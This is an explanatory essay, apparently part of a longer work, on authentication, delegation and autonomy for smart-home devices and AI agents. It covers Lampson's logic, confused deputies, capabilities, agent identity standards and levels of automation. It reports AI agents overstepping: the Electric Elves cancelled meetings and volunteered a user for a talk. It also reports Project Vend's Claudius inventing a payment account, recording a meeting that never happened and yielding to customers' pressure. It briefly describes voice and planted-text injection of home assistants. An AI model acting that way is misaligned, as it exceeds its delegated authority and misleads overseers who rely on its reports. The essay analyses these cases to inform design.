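*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) distinguishes authentication, which answers "Who said this?", from authorization, which answers "Who is trusted to access this?" An access control list, which records who may do what to an object, usually determines who is trusted. The team worked at the computer company Digital Equipment Corporation, where a request could pass through two machines and several programs before it reached a file. A spoken request in a smart home takes a similar route.

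People communicate with a computer only through channels, such as a wire from a keyboard or a stream of messages encrypted with a particular key. The lock's program therefore has to work out who a message is from, given only that it arrived under a certain key.

### A calculus of who says what

Lampson and colleagues devised a small logic for the task. Its principals include people, machines, groups and channels, and it combines them in a few ways.

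| Expression | Meaning | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| A says s | Others may proceed as though A had made the statement s | Owner says "open" |
| A ⇒ B | A speaks for B | The key in the owner's phone ⇒ Owner |
| A ∧ B | A and B jointly, who say only what both of them say | Owner ∧ Neighbour |
| A quoting B | A, when it attributes a statement to B | Assistant quoting Guest |
| A as R | A acting in a role, with less authority than A has | Owner as Host |
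| B for A | B acting on A's behalf, after both have agreed to it | Assistant for Owner |

"Says" is a technical term, so A can "say" something while asleep or abroad. Requests also count as statements, so "open" means "it would be a good thing to open the door".

Formally, A ⇒ B means that A = A ∧ B, so whatever A says, A and B say jointly. This gives the rule that the lock needs most: if A ⇒ B and A says s, then B says s. Quoting is much weaker, because an assistant that quotes the guest "could be mistaken or lying", and the guest may not have said what the assistant reports.

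A principal can let another speak for it under the handoff rule:

If A says (B ⇒ A), then B ⇒ A.

If A says that B speaks for A, the rule makes it true, even though saying something doesn't generally make it true. A loses nothing by this, because A could have repeated everything B said anyway. Anyone who already speaks for A can also hand off A's authority, which is convenient for a phone acting on its owner's instructions but risky for a group. Suppose the lock admits a group called Family, and each member speaks for the group. A teenager could then say that a friend speaks for Family, and the friend could open the door and admit more friends. Lampson and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is too powerful for groups and recommend assuming it only in selected cases.

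Roles let a principal use less than its full authority. A machine's role can be the program it is running. The lock's list could name "Assistant as ApprovedSoftware" instead of the assistant itself, and the lock would then ignore requests from an assistant running an unapproved program. A digest, which is a short code calculated from the program's text, identifies the program. Every software update changes the digest, so somebody, probably the maker, has to approve each new version.

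### The guest at the door

Suppose the lock's maker replaces the lock's PIN rule with this logic. The lock's list contains two entries, Owner and Assistant for Owner. When the owner set up the devices, the lock stored that a key K speaks for the assistant. The guest calls through the letterbox, and the owner has not delegated any authority.

1. K says Guest says "open". This is the message as it arrives.
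2. K ⇒ Assistant. The lock stored this during setup.
3. Assistant says Guest says "open". This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. Assistant quoting Guest says "open". This is line 3 in another notation.

The derivation can't go any further because nothing connects "Assistant quoting Guest" to an entry on the list, so the door should stay locked. The program also can't conclude that the guest said "open", and that conclusion wouldn't help, because the guest isn't on the list either.

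Now suppose that before leaving for the restaurant the owner delegates to the assistant and tells it to let the guest in.

1. Owner says (Assistant quoting Owner ⇒ Assistant for Owner). The owner's phone signs this, and it is the delegation.
2. Assistant quoting Owner says the same thing. The assistant thereby accepts the delegation.
3. Assistant quoting Owner ⇒ Assistant for Owner. The owner and the assistant jointly speak for "Assistant for Owner", so the handoff rule makes their joint statement true.
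4. K says Owner says "open". The assistant sends this after the guest calls.
5. Assistant quoting Owner says "open". This follows from line 4, because K ⇒ Assistant.
6. Assistant for Owner says "open". This follows from lines 3 and 5.

The door should open because "Assistant for Owner" is on its list. Lampson and colleagues require both the owner and the assistant to consent to the delegation, because a statement made as "Assistant for Owner" carries the authority of both. The combined name also lets the owner limit the assistant's access. The owner could instead list "Assistant for Owner" for the lights and only "Owner" for the door.

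Line 4 attributes the request to the owner, who has not mentioned the door since she left. The guest doesn't appear in the message. If a stranger had called through the letterbox and the assistant had mistaken the stranger's voice for the guest's, the lock would have received the same message and opened.

The owner could make a narrower grant by putting "Owner as Host" on the list and saying that Assistant quoting Guest ⇒ Owner as Host. Line 4 of the original derivation would then lead to "Owner as Host says 'open'", and the guest's name would stay in the record. This would exclude a stranger whom the assistant recognised as a stranger, but the lock would still depend on the assistant to tell one voice from another. The maker's PIN doesn't have that weakness, but a shared secret speaks for everybody who knows it, and people in the street may overhear a PIN shouted through a letterbox.

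### Ending a delegation

In Digital's system, a delegation normally lasted about 30 minutes, after which the machine holding it had to request a renewal. Short lifetimes limit the damage if someone takes over the machine. But if the owner's phone is off during her flight, the delegation lapses and the guest is locked out again.

Lampson and colleagues suggest requiring two sources to agree. The owner's phone could sign a delegation for the whole week that is valid only with a fresh countersignature, which a hub in the house renews every half hour. The owner can end the delegation early by telling the hub to stop renewing the countersignature. An intruder who controlled the hub could delay this, but couldn't create a delegation that the phone had never signed.

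They did not work out what should happen when a program keeps running after its user has logged out, and called the problem a tricky balance of convenience, availability and security. In 1992 this was a special case that arose with long calculations, but a lock or a charger normally runs with no user logged in.

### The confused deputy

A stranger who gets in this way has no authority of her own. The assistant has used the owner's authority on her behalf, which makes it a "confused deputy". The term comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, about an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Hardy writes that customers could use the company's compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Engineers had given the compiler a licence to write to files in its own directory so that it could record statistics there. Tymshare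 kept its billing records in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the company's bills.

The code that wrote the output had been correct until the engineers added the licence. Blocking the compiler from writing to the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed, while blocking the whole directory would have stopped people with a legitimate reason to write there. The engineers tried adding a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy traces the trouble to the compiler having some authority from the customer and some from the company, with no way to specify which it was using for which file.

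A Burger King television advertisement activated phones and home speakers around the country on 12 April 2017. Kell (2017), in *Burger King's New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission*, describes the script, in which an actor explains that 15 seconds is too short to list the Whopper's ingredients and then says, "Okay Google, what is the Whopper burger?" The devices responded by listing the ingredients, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Burger King launches TV ad that triggers Google Home*. Google quickly blocked the advertisement's sound clip, but its speakers still answered when a person in the room asked the same question, as Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017) reports.

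In the terms of the calculus, the smart speakers treated the microphone as a channel that speaks for the household, but the advertisement showed that it speaks for anything audible, including the television. The ad did little harm because the answer was public information, but the same speakers could also control devices and buy things. Blocking that recording did not prevent other advertisers from doing the same.

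The two accidents need different remedies. A speaker that reliably recognised its owner's voice would have ignored the actor. Better identification wouldn't have saved Tymshare's bills, because the operating system had correctly identified the compiler, and a genuine customer was running it. A home assistant can fail in both ways. Even if it recognises the guest correctly, it may use the owner's authority to carry out the guest's request.

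### Capabilities

Hardy's remedy is a capability, which combines a reference to an object with the right to use it. Tymshare's customers would have given the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A customer with no right to write to the billing file could not have supplied a capability for it. The compiler would have used a separate capability to write its statistics, so it could not have confused the two authorities.

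Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* contrasts two commands that copy a file on a Unix computer. In "cp foo.txt bar.txt", the user gives the copying program two names, and the program has to find and open the files itself, so it needs access to every file the user might name. In "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the user's command interpreter opens the two files and passes the open files to the program, which could do its work with no other access. Computers today support both methods but run nearly all programs with the user's full access, so a game of solitaire can read its player's email.

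For the household, the owner could send the guest's phone a capability to open the front door, such as a long random number that nobody could guess. The phone would attach the number to a request, the assistant would pass both to the lock, and the lock would check the number regardless of who sent it. The assistant would need no general right to open the door. A stranger could still call through the letterbox, but the assistant would have no number to forward. The guest couldn't just call out either, because the number would be too long to say aloud, so this solution gives up some of the convenience that makes people buy voice assistants.

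Forbidding the guest to forward the capability to a friend would prevent less than it seems to, because the guest can also open the door for the friend in person. The owner can protect herself better by keeping a way to cancel the guest's access. She gives the guest a capability for an intermediary program that passes requests to the lock, and switches the program off when the guest leaves. Miller and Shapiro describe such programs in answer to earlier claims that capability systems couldn't support revocation.

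Hardy says capability-based systems performed excellently and were usually smaller than equivalent systems based on access lists. He gives no measurements, and his employer sold such a system. The case for capabilities rests more on the argument about the two masters, which doesn't depend on these claims.

### Who can really open the door

Miller and Shapiro also draw a technical distinction between permission and authority. Permission is a direct right to use an object. Authority covers every effect a program can have on the object, including effects through cooperating programs. If Alice has permission to read a file and sends Bob copies, Bob has authority to read it but not permission. Authority in this sense is a kind of ability, and differs from the standing to decide what others may do. The stranger at the letterbox has this kind of authority over the bolt if the assistant will pass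 on her request. But nobody has given her a right to come in, let alone the owner's institutional power to invite others.

*Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) formally defines permission and authority, but the words still confuse engineers. When Nicol (2026) proposed a single new term for both in the mailing-list thread *Permity*, Miller objected that security needs the distinction as much as physics needs the one between heat and temperature. He classed the confused deputy as a case of excess authority, in which somebody can cause more than anyone intended. In the same thread, Alan Karp gave the example of a home page that only the administrator and the web server have permission to read. The server shows the page to anyone who asks, but someone who looked only at permissions might think it a safe place for secrets.

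An owner who checks her lock's settings could make the same mistake. The list may show one person and one voice assistant, even though anyone whose voice reaches a microphone can open the door. Karp adds that a program's authority changes when an object it uses starts to behave differently, even if every permission stays the same. An update that made the assistant less strict about unfamiliar voices would therefore give strangers access to the house without changing the lock's list.

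### Lists and tokens in working standards

Matter, a smart-home standard that Apple, Google, Amazon and many device makers support, puts an access control list on each device. Each entry specifies who may send commands, how they must prove their identity, which functions they may use and their level of access, from viewing a setting to administering the device. Whoever adds the device to the home network gets the first administrator entry. After that, the device accepts only requests that an entry allows, and it can check the list without contacting a server.

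The "who" in a Matter entry is normally a controller, such as a hub or a phone, or a group of controllers. A controller proves its identity with a certificate, which corresponds to "K ⇒ Assistant" in the derivation. An ordinary command has no field for the name of the person who asked, so the lock's program can establish that the assistant says "open" but not that the assistant is quoting the guest. PINs partly make up for this. A lock can require a PIN with a remote request to open, and it can link different PINs to different users, so a guest can use their own PIN instead of the owner's.

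The standard known as RFC 9200, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2022, uses tokens instead. It adapts OAuth, the system that lets an app use someone's online account without learning the password, to devices with little memory or power. A guest's phone could use it as follows:

1. The owner tells an authorization server that the guest may open the front door until Sunday.
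2. The phone identifies itself to the server and requests access to the lock.
3. The server returns a signed token that specifies the lock, the permitted action, the expiry time and a key that the phone holds.
4. The phone sends the token to the lock and proves that it has the key.
5. The lock checks the signature, the expiry time and the permitted action, and draws the bolt.

The server has in effect certified that the phone's key speaks for the owner about opening this door. As with a capability, the guest presents the right along with the request, but a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key. The lock doesn't have to contact the server at step 5, so the guest can get in when the broadband is down. For the same reason, the lock may keep accepting a token the owner has cancelled until it expires. The lock can instead check each token with the server, but then it depends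 on the connection. Some cheap devices have no reliable clock, so the standard also allows a token that lasts for a set time after the device receives it.

Neither standard prevents a confused deputy. If the assistant has its own entry on a Matter list, or its own token, and uses it on behalf of whoever speaks, the lock will accept the request.

### Identity for AI agents

Language models have made these questions more pressing because they can choose which services to contact and what to ask for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth and the sign-in standard OpenID Connect with separate credentials for the user, the agent and the delegation between them. A service could then check which agent is acting, for whom, and within what limits. The proposal resembles "B for A", but adds a method for turning limits that a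 user states in ordinary language into permissions that a program can enforce.

Many people instead give an agent their own password. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that nobody can then tell afterwards whether the agent or the user acted. In the calculus, the service records "Owner says s" when it should record "Agent for Owner says s". Long-lived tokens that work for anyone who holds them cause a similar problem, and people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

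NIST's own work is at an early stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, is a draft concept paper from February that consists largely of questions, including how an agent can prove its authority to perform a specific action and how to handle delegation. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a listing for a conference talk in November. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of the NIST centre responsible, offers a summary of the responses but still invites comments, and a draft project description has yet to follow. (The "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's current name for AI.)

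Several technical specifications are further along, though most remain unfinished.

| Work | What it is for | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues' credentials | Linking a user, an agent and a delegation | Research proposal |
| NIST's demonstration project | Example systems for businesses | Planned |
| Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments | Identifying programs that work across several systems | Emerging standard, developed through IETF drafts |
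| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Using a person's existing sign-in to obtain a token for another service | Emerging standard, developed as an IETF draft |
| Transaction Tokens | Carrying the original authorization along a chain of programs, so that each gets no more than it needs | In development, as an IETF draft |
| FIDO agent credentials | Tying an agent's credential to its user's identity | Early work |
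| Rich Authorization Requests | Requesting narrowly defined permissions | Published IETF standard |

Households will probably wait longer than businesses. Booth and colleagues limit the initial project to businesses, which control both their agents and the systems those agents use. Individuals' agents are left for a possible later stage. NIST considers consumer uses harder because a company may be unable to tell a customer from the customer's agent, particularly if the two share a password. It expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

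### What credentials cannot show

Even a perfect system of credentials establishes only who said something. The calculus has no general rule for inferring s from "A says s". If the bolt jams and the lock still reports "locked", the report has a valid signature but is false. A faulty device in a group can mislead the others in the same way.

Credentials also can't show that the principal wanted what the message requests. The owner's delegation covers opening the door, so a request to open it is valid whether the assistant heard the guest correctly or mistook a line from a film for the guest's voice. Text planted in ordinary content has also caused home assistants to issue commands their owners never intended. The lock can't detect this, because the assistant signs those commands with its usual key.

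The assistant could ask the owner to confirm each request on her phone. Her answer would be better evidence of what she wants, provided she reads the question. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who receive too many such prompts learn to press "allow" just so they can continue. An owner who has approved thirty requests about lights and blinds that day may well approve one about the front door without reading it.

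## Authority to decide for people

An owner who doesn't want to answer thirty questions a day has to let her devices make some decisions without her. When she delegates, she gives a device the authority to act in a stated range of matters, and she can give it more or less authority. For example, she might let the thermostat suggest a temperature, set one unless she objects, or set one without notifying her.

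### Ten levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying the remote operation of undersea vehicles, drew up a scale of ten levels for dividing decisions between a person and a computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, developed the scale into a method for deciding what to automate and how far. The levels look like this for a thermostat that helps choose tonight's temperature.

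| Level | What the computer does | What the thermostat does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The owner turns a dial |
| 2 | Offers every option | Lists all the temperatures and their costs |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Lists 18, 19 and 20 degrees |
| 4 | Suggests one | Suggests 19 |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Sets 19 after she taps "yes" |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | Sets 19 in ten minutes unless she taps "no" |
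| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | Sets 19 and sends her a message |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person if she asks | Sets 19 and shows it in the app if she looks |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person if the program sees fit | Sets 19 and sends a message only for large changes |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Sets 19, and the dial does nothing |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most to somebody who isn't paying attention. If an owner is asleep when the message arrives, her silence counts as a refusal at level 5 and as agreement at level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what she finds out afterwards, which matters because she can't correct a mistake she never hears about.

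Parasuraman and colleagues also split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A smoke alarm automates the first two almost completely and leaves the other two to the person who hears it. For each stage, they advise designers to consider first how automation affects the person, who may lose track of what is going on, trust the machine too much or get out of practice. Designers then consider how reliable the automation is and the consequences of a wrong decision.

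Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels of automation more seriously than he expected. Critics object that, on a single scale, more automation always means less human control. A thermostat that runs the heating all winter without prompting its owner, but has a large button that overrides it immediately, is both highly automatic and entirely under its owner's control.

### Five roles for the user

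*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a shorter scale for AI agents, based on what is left for the user to do. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 she is a collaborator, who plans and carries out tasks alongside the agent and can take over its work at any time. At level 3 she is a consultant, who gives preferences and asks for changes but may be unable to take over. At level 4 she is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. At level 5 she is an observer, who has a log to read and an emergency off-switch.

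If the owner asked for the house to be ready for her mother's visit, a level 2 agent would draft a plan, and she might cross out the flowers and book the taxi herself. A level 4 agent would order the food and heat the guest room, and perhaps ask for her approval only before spending more than £80.

Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. Autonomy here means only independence from the user. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. A program that does sums in the background all day has a lot of autonomy, even though it can do nothing else.

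The labels are easy to misread. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents this scale alongside one that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, which names the AI's role instead of the user's. "Consultant" refers to the AI at level 2 of the 2023 scale but to the user at level 3 of the newer one, so a buyer told that a product works at "consultant level" needs to know which scale is meant. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has already adopted the newer scale for rating agents that organisations build for themselves, with stricter controls at higher levels.

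Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level of autonomy by first running it without help. If it fails, a user gives approvals, then advice, and so on until it succeeds. The least help it needs to succeed determines its level. This partly undoes the separation they argue for between autonomy and capability, because the test measures what the agent can do alone. A charger that asks its owner a question every evening, and goes ahead anyway if she doesn't reply, would pass the first round and be rated fully autonomous.

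They also propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A new tool could invalidate the certificate, so a smart object that gets frequent updates might need frequent renewals. A certificate would not settle the problems they raise about level 4, such as consent fatigue and the risk that the agent will not recognise which actions are consequential enough to ask about.

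### When to act, ask or wait

A program can make that judgement by comparing the consequences of each choice. For example, at four o'clock on a winter afternoon, a thermostat has to decide whether to have the house warm by six. The owner comes straight home on four such days out of five. If she doesn't, £3 will have been spent heating an empty house.

Acting on the best guess therefore costs an expected 0.2 × £3 = 60p. Asking her means interrupting her at work, which she would pay 20p to avoid. She takes ten minutes to reply on average, and each minute's delay costs 1p because the house will be a little colder at six. Asking therefore costs 30p in all. The program could also wait until half past four, when her phone's location usually shows whether she has left work. The thirty-minute delay would cost 30p and a one-in-twenty chance of error would add 15p, for a total of 45p.

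| Situation | Act | Ask | Wait | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day | 60p | 30p | 45p | Ask |
| She is in a long meeting and takes an hour to reply | 60p | 80p | 45p | Wait |
| A weekday when she comes home 49 times in 50 | 6p | 30p | More than 30p | Act |

Small changes in circumstances alter the best choice, so a fixed rule such as "always ask about heating" will often be wrong. The example also assumes that the owner eventually answers and that her answer is right.

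If she might not answer, the program needs a rule for when to stop waiting and decide for itself. On the ordinary day she has about a one-in-ten chance of replying in any given minute, and a reply would save the 60p expected cost of guessing. Waiting one more minute is therefore worth about 6p and costs 1p. If her chance of replying stays the same, this is still true in the fortieth minute, and the program should keep waiting. It should give up once a minute's delay costs more than about 6p, for example at half past five, when it might cost 10p. In practice it should probably give up earlier, because somebody who hasn't replied to a message after forty minutes may well not have seen it.

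### The Electric Elves

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes a University of Southern California research group's experience with a system that handled its authority to decide for people badly. About ten people used the system, called the Electric Elves, between June and December 2000. Each had an assistant program called Friday, which tracked its user's location through an office computer or a handheld computer with GPS. Friday could tell colleagues that the user was running late, postpone or cancel a meeting, volunteer the user to give a talk and order lunch.

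In an early version, each Friday agent learned from examples. It recorded a dozen facts about each situation along with what the user wanted, and derived one set of rules for what to do and another for whether to ask first. When the rules required it to ask, it waited however long the user took to answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided without the user.

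This version ran day and night and failed badly. One Friday cancelled its user's meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. Another cancelled the whole group's weekly meeting when the five minutes ran out. A third postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a talk he didn't want to give. These errors took effect because the group had agreed to let a Friday's announcement move a meeting or commit a speaker, which gave each program institutional power over people who weren't its user.

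The time limit did not depend on where the user was. People took an average of five minutes to answer at their desks, an hour on the handheld computer and two days to decide about a talk. If replies arrive at a steady rate, as the team assumes in its model, 63 per cent of replies from a desk would arrive within five minutes, but only 8 per cent of those from a handheld and about one in 600 of those about talks.

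Scerri and colleagues replaced the time limit with a planned sequence of moves. The program might ask the user, postpone the meeting to buy time, ask again and finally decide for itself. For the simple plan "ask, then decide at time T", the expected value is:

EU = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> P(t) × [Q<sub>user</sub> − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) × [Q<sub>program</sub> − W(T)]

P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q is the expected quality of each party's decision and W is the penalty for keeping everyone waiting. The integral covers replies that arrive before T, and the last term covers the case where none does. Postponing carries an immediate penalty, but it moves the deadline back, so W grows more slowly for a while.

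For a small meeting with the user in the office, the model gave a value of 14.8 for deciding alone, 41.9 for asking and then deciding, and −277 for asking and waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting with the user out of the building, asking and then deciding had a value of 14.6, no more than deciding alone. The team proved that no single sequence of asking and deciding is best in every setting, and that a program has no reason to take a decision back from the user if the harm from delay rises steadily and the chance of a reply never changes.

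The new Fridays used a Markov decision process, a method that works out the best action for every possible state by looking ahead at what could follow. Each meeting had 2,800 states, which covered details such as the user's location and the time left. Mistaken cancellations carried a heavy penalty, and no Friday could postpone a meeting more than three times. Users could also add their own rules, and some forbade their Fridays to move meetings to lunchtime.

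Unexpectedly, as the team raised the penalty for postponing a meeting, the programs prompted their users for a decision more often at first and then less often. A program can safely postpone without asking when the penalty is low and safely rule out postponing when it is very high, so the user's opinion is most useful in between.

Over seven months the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were moved or cancelled, and the programs handled at least half of those changes without the user. None of the four disasters happened again, and the remaining mistakes were mostly asking a few minutes too early. One research group produced these results with its own software and also judged which decisions were reasonable. But the programs did much better than with the five-minute limit, and the model explains why.

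The system had drawbacks for its users. Their whereabouts appeared on a web page, and some started arriving at meetings a minute or two early so that Friday would not judge them late and postpone the meeting. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a later account of what went wrong, lists privacy and office social norms among the project's lessons.

### A shop with a language model in charge

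The Fridays' designers had assigned a penalty to each kind of mistake. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs gave a language model much wider discretion and no such penalties. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how a version of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment.

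Claudius's instructions were to make a profit and avoid going bankrupt. It chose what to stock, searched the web for suppliers and dealt with customers over the office chat system. It set prices and gave discounts without needing anyone's approval. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, but Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and selling them at a loss caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. For a while, it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

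Customers talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted and giving things away, including a tungsten cube. It offered 25 per cent off to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99 per cent of its customers. When somebody pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that being trained as a helpful assistant made Claudius too ready to agree. Claudius was in effect another confused deputy, because it used its employers' authority over prices on the customers' behalf.

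At the end of March it also described a conversation with an employee who didn't exist, then claimed it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. A level 5 user relies on the agent's own record to decide when to press the off-switch, so these notes would have misled her.

In a second phase, Anthropic upgraded the model and made other changes. The Decoder reports that Claudius also got a superior, an AI "chief executive" called Seymour Cash, which set business goals and approved strategies. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, giveaways halved and the shop moved towards profit, though the report calls the results of the new hierarchy mixed. The improvement can't all be attributed to the supervisor, because the model had also changed. Anthropic had warned earlier that agents built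 on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons, which is a reason to doubt that one can reliably check another. An ordinary program that blocked any sale below cost would have prevented the loss on the cubes, however persuasive the customers were.

### When every car asks at once

Asking a person first works as a precaution only if somebody is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and traffic lights went dark at major junctions. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

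Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a junction where every driver must stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may still send staff a request to confirm it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but the power cut caused a surge of these requests, and the backlog added to the congestion. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo eventually told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

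A backlog can build quickly. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally get five, so nobody waits. If a power cut raises that to 40 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes it reaches 200, and the next car to ask waits ten minutes in the road. The thermostat's calculation treated the owner's reply time as independent of the question, but the taxis waited longer when more of them were asking, and the same event made them all unsure at once.

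Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile phone networks failed in the same power cut. The greater risk it describes is that hundreds of stationary taxis could obstruct the emergency response to an earthquake or a fire. The taxis also got in one another's way. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, notes that staff may need to free certain cars before others can move, which is difficult if they treat each car separately.

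Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed and blamed an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants regulation of how such companies use remote staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Waymo's own remedy was a software update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts to use at dark signals, which should reduce the number of requests to remote staff. The cars also need something harmless to do when no answer comes. A Friday could postpone the meeting, but a car that stands still in a junction holds up the people behind it.

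### Following a robot through smoke

All these designs assume that people will step in when a device is wrong. A 2016 experiment gives some reason to doubt this. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a robot lead each participant through an office building to a meeting room. The robot did this well for half of them, but with the rest it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot, now lit up and pointing with its arms, directed people to an exit they had not used before, although they could have left the way they came in.

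All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just seen it get lost. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still didn't leave by the route they knew.

The sample is small enough that, if one person in five would refuse to follow an unreliable robot, a group of 13 would still contain no refusers about one time in twenty. The participants also knew that a university had invited them, and could reasonably suppose that it wouldn't let a robot lead them into danger. Following the robot wasn't foolish in itself, since it might have had information about the fire that they lacked. But the people who had watched it go in circles had evidence that it navigated badly. By Raz's test, a guide that gets lost has a weak claim to their obedience, yet under pressure they seem to have given that evidence very little weight.

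### Living with a learning thermostat

*Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) reports interviews with 23 people who had a Nest learning thermostat, ten of whom also kept a diary for three weeks. The participants generally liked the thermostat but found its learning less useful than they had hoped. It recorded what they did but could not determine why. If someone turns up the heating on a Tuesday because she has a cold, the program may wrongly treat the change as a preference for a warmer house every Tuesday.

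The users also had trouble understanding why the temperature had changed, and some developed workarounds. Yang and Newman suggest letting people mark an action as an exception, so that the program doesn't learn from it. When the owner has a cold, she could do this with one tap, which is far less work than checking every new schedule.

Having more time is one likely reason these households questioned their thermostat while the people in the smoke didn't question the robot. A household that gets a cold bedroom tonight can try another setting tomorrow, and each time it learns whether it was right to interfere. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to show that time is the cause.

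In most homes, too, a device's decisions affect people other than the person who set it up. Christine Geeng and Franziska Roesner, in *Who's In Control?* (2019), studied 18 people in shared smart homes through interviews and short questionnaires during daily life. The person who installed the devices had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and repairing them, and parents and children negotiated over their use. Most of the participants were installers, so the study probably understates how the others felt.

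An installer can therefore delegate decisions about rooms that belong equally to someone else. When a thermostat requests approval from "the user" for 18 degrees, the request normally goes to whoever has the app. A partner who is at home all day in that temperature may never see the request, so a level 5 device would look much the same to her as one that requests her husband's approval.

### Masters, partners and a toaster that wants to be used

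The marketing researchers Novak and Hoffman describe three styles of relationship between people and their smart objects. They borrow from psychologists who plot how people behave towards one another on two scales, from submissive to dominant and from cold to warm. In a master-servant relationship, one party leads and the other goes along. In a partnership, the two are more nearly equal and cooperate. In an unstable relationship, their roles don't fit, as when both try to lead.

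The person need not be the master. An owner who tells a speaker to turn off the lights is the master, but the researchers who hurried to meetings so that their Fridays wouldn't postpone them had begun to adapt to a servant. If a couple turned a learning thermostat down every evening and it turned itself up every morning, the relationship would count as unstable. The styles describe how a relationship works, not whether it should work that way. A person can have a friendly partnership with a device even if nobody else in the house agreed to let it make decisions.

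Some designers want devices to act openly as partners. In *Objects with Intent* (2016), Marco Rozendaal of Delft University of Technology proposes everyday things whose behaviour shows what they are trying to do. He and his colleagues later worked with Fizzy, a ball that moves by itself to encourage children in hospital to play, and whose purpose a child can see without instructions.

Brad is a toaster that the designer Simone Rebaudengo made in 2012 for a project called *Addicted Products*. It is connected to other toasters and compares how often each gets used. People host these toasters instead of owning them. If Brad's host makes too little toast, Brad jiggles its lever to get attention, and if that doesn't help, it arranges to move to another home. Rebaudengo intended Brad partly as a provocation, but the rule of sending idle appliances to people who will use them is quite sensible.

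Such displays can mislead people about what a device is. Brad's fidgeting looks like longing, but a host who feels guilty about eating cereal is reacting to a usage counter. The display also doesn't show whose interests the device serves, since a toaster designed to sell a company's bread could fidget the same way and seem just as innocent.

Hiding the goal would be worse, though. A plain toaster that disappeared one morning because a server had reassigned it would be more bewildering than Brad, whose fidgeting at least warns the host of what the program will do next. Rozendaal's proposal is stronger where the display predicts the device's behaviour than where it suggests feelings or skill. Robinette's robot made its intention clear by pointing at an exit, but the people who followed it couldn't tell from its arms how likely it was to be right. If it had lowered its arms when its program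 lost track of the route, they would have had a reason to look for the door they came in by.

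## Authority among devices: which one prevails

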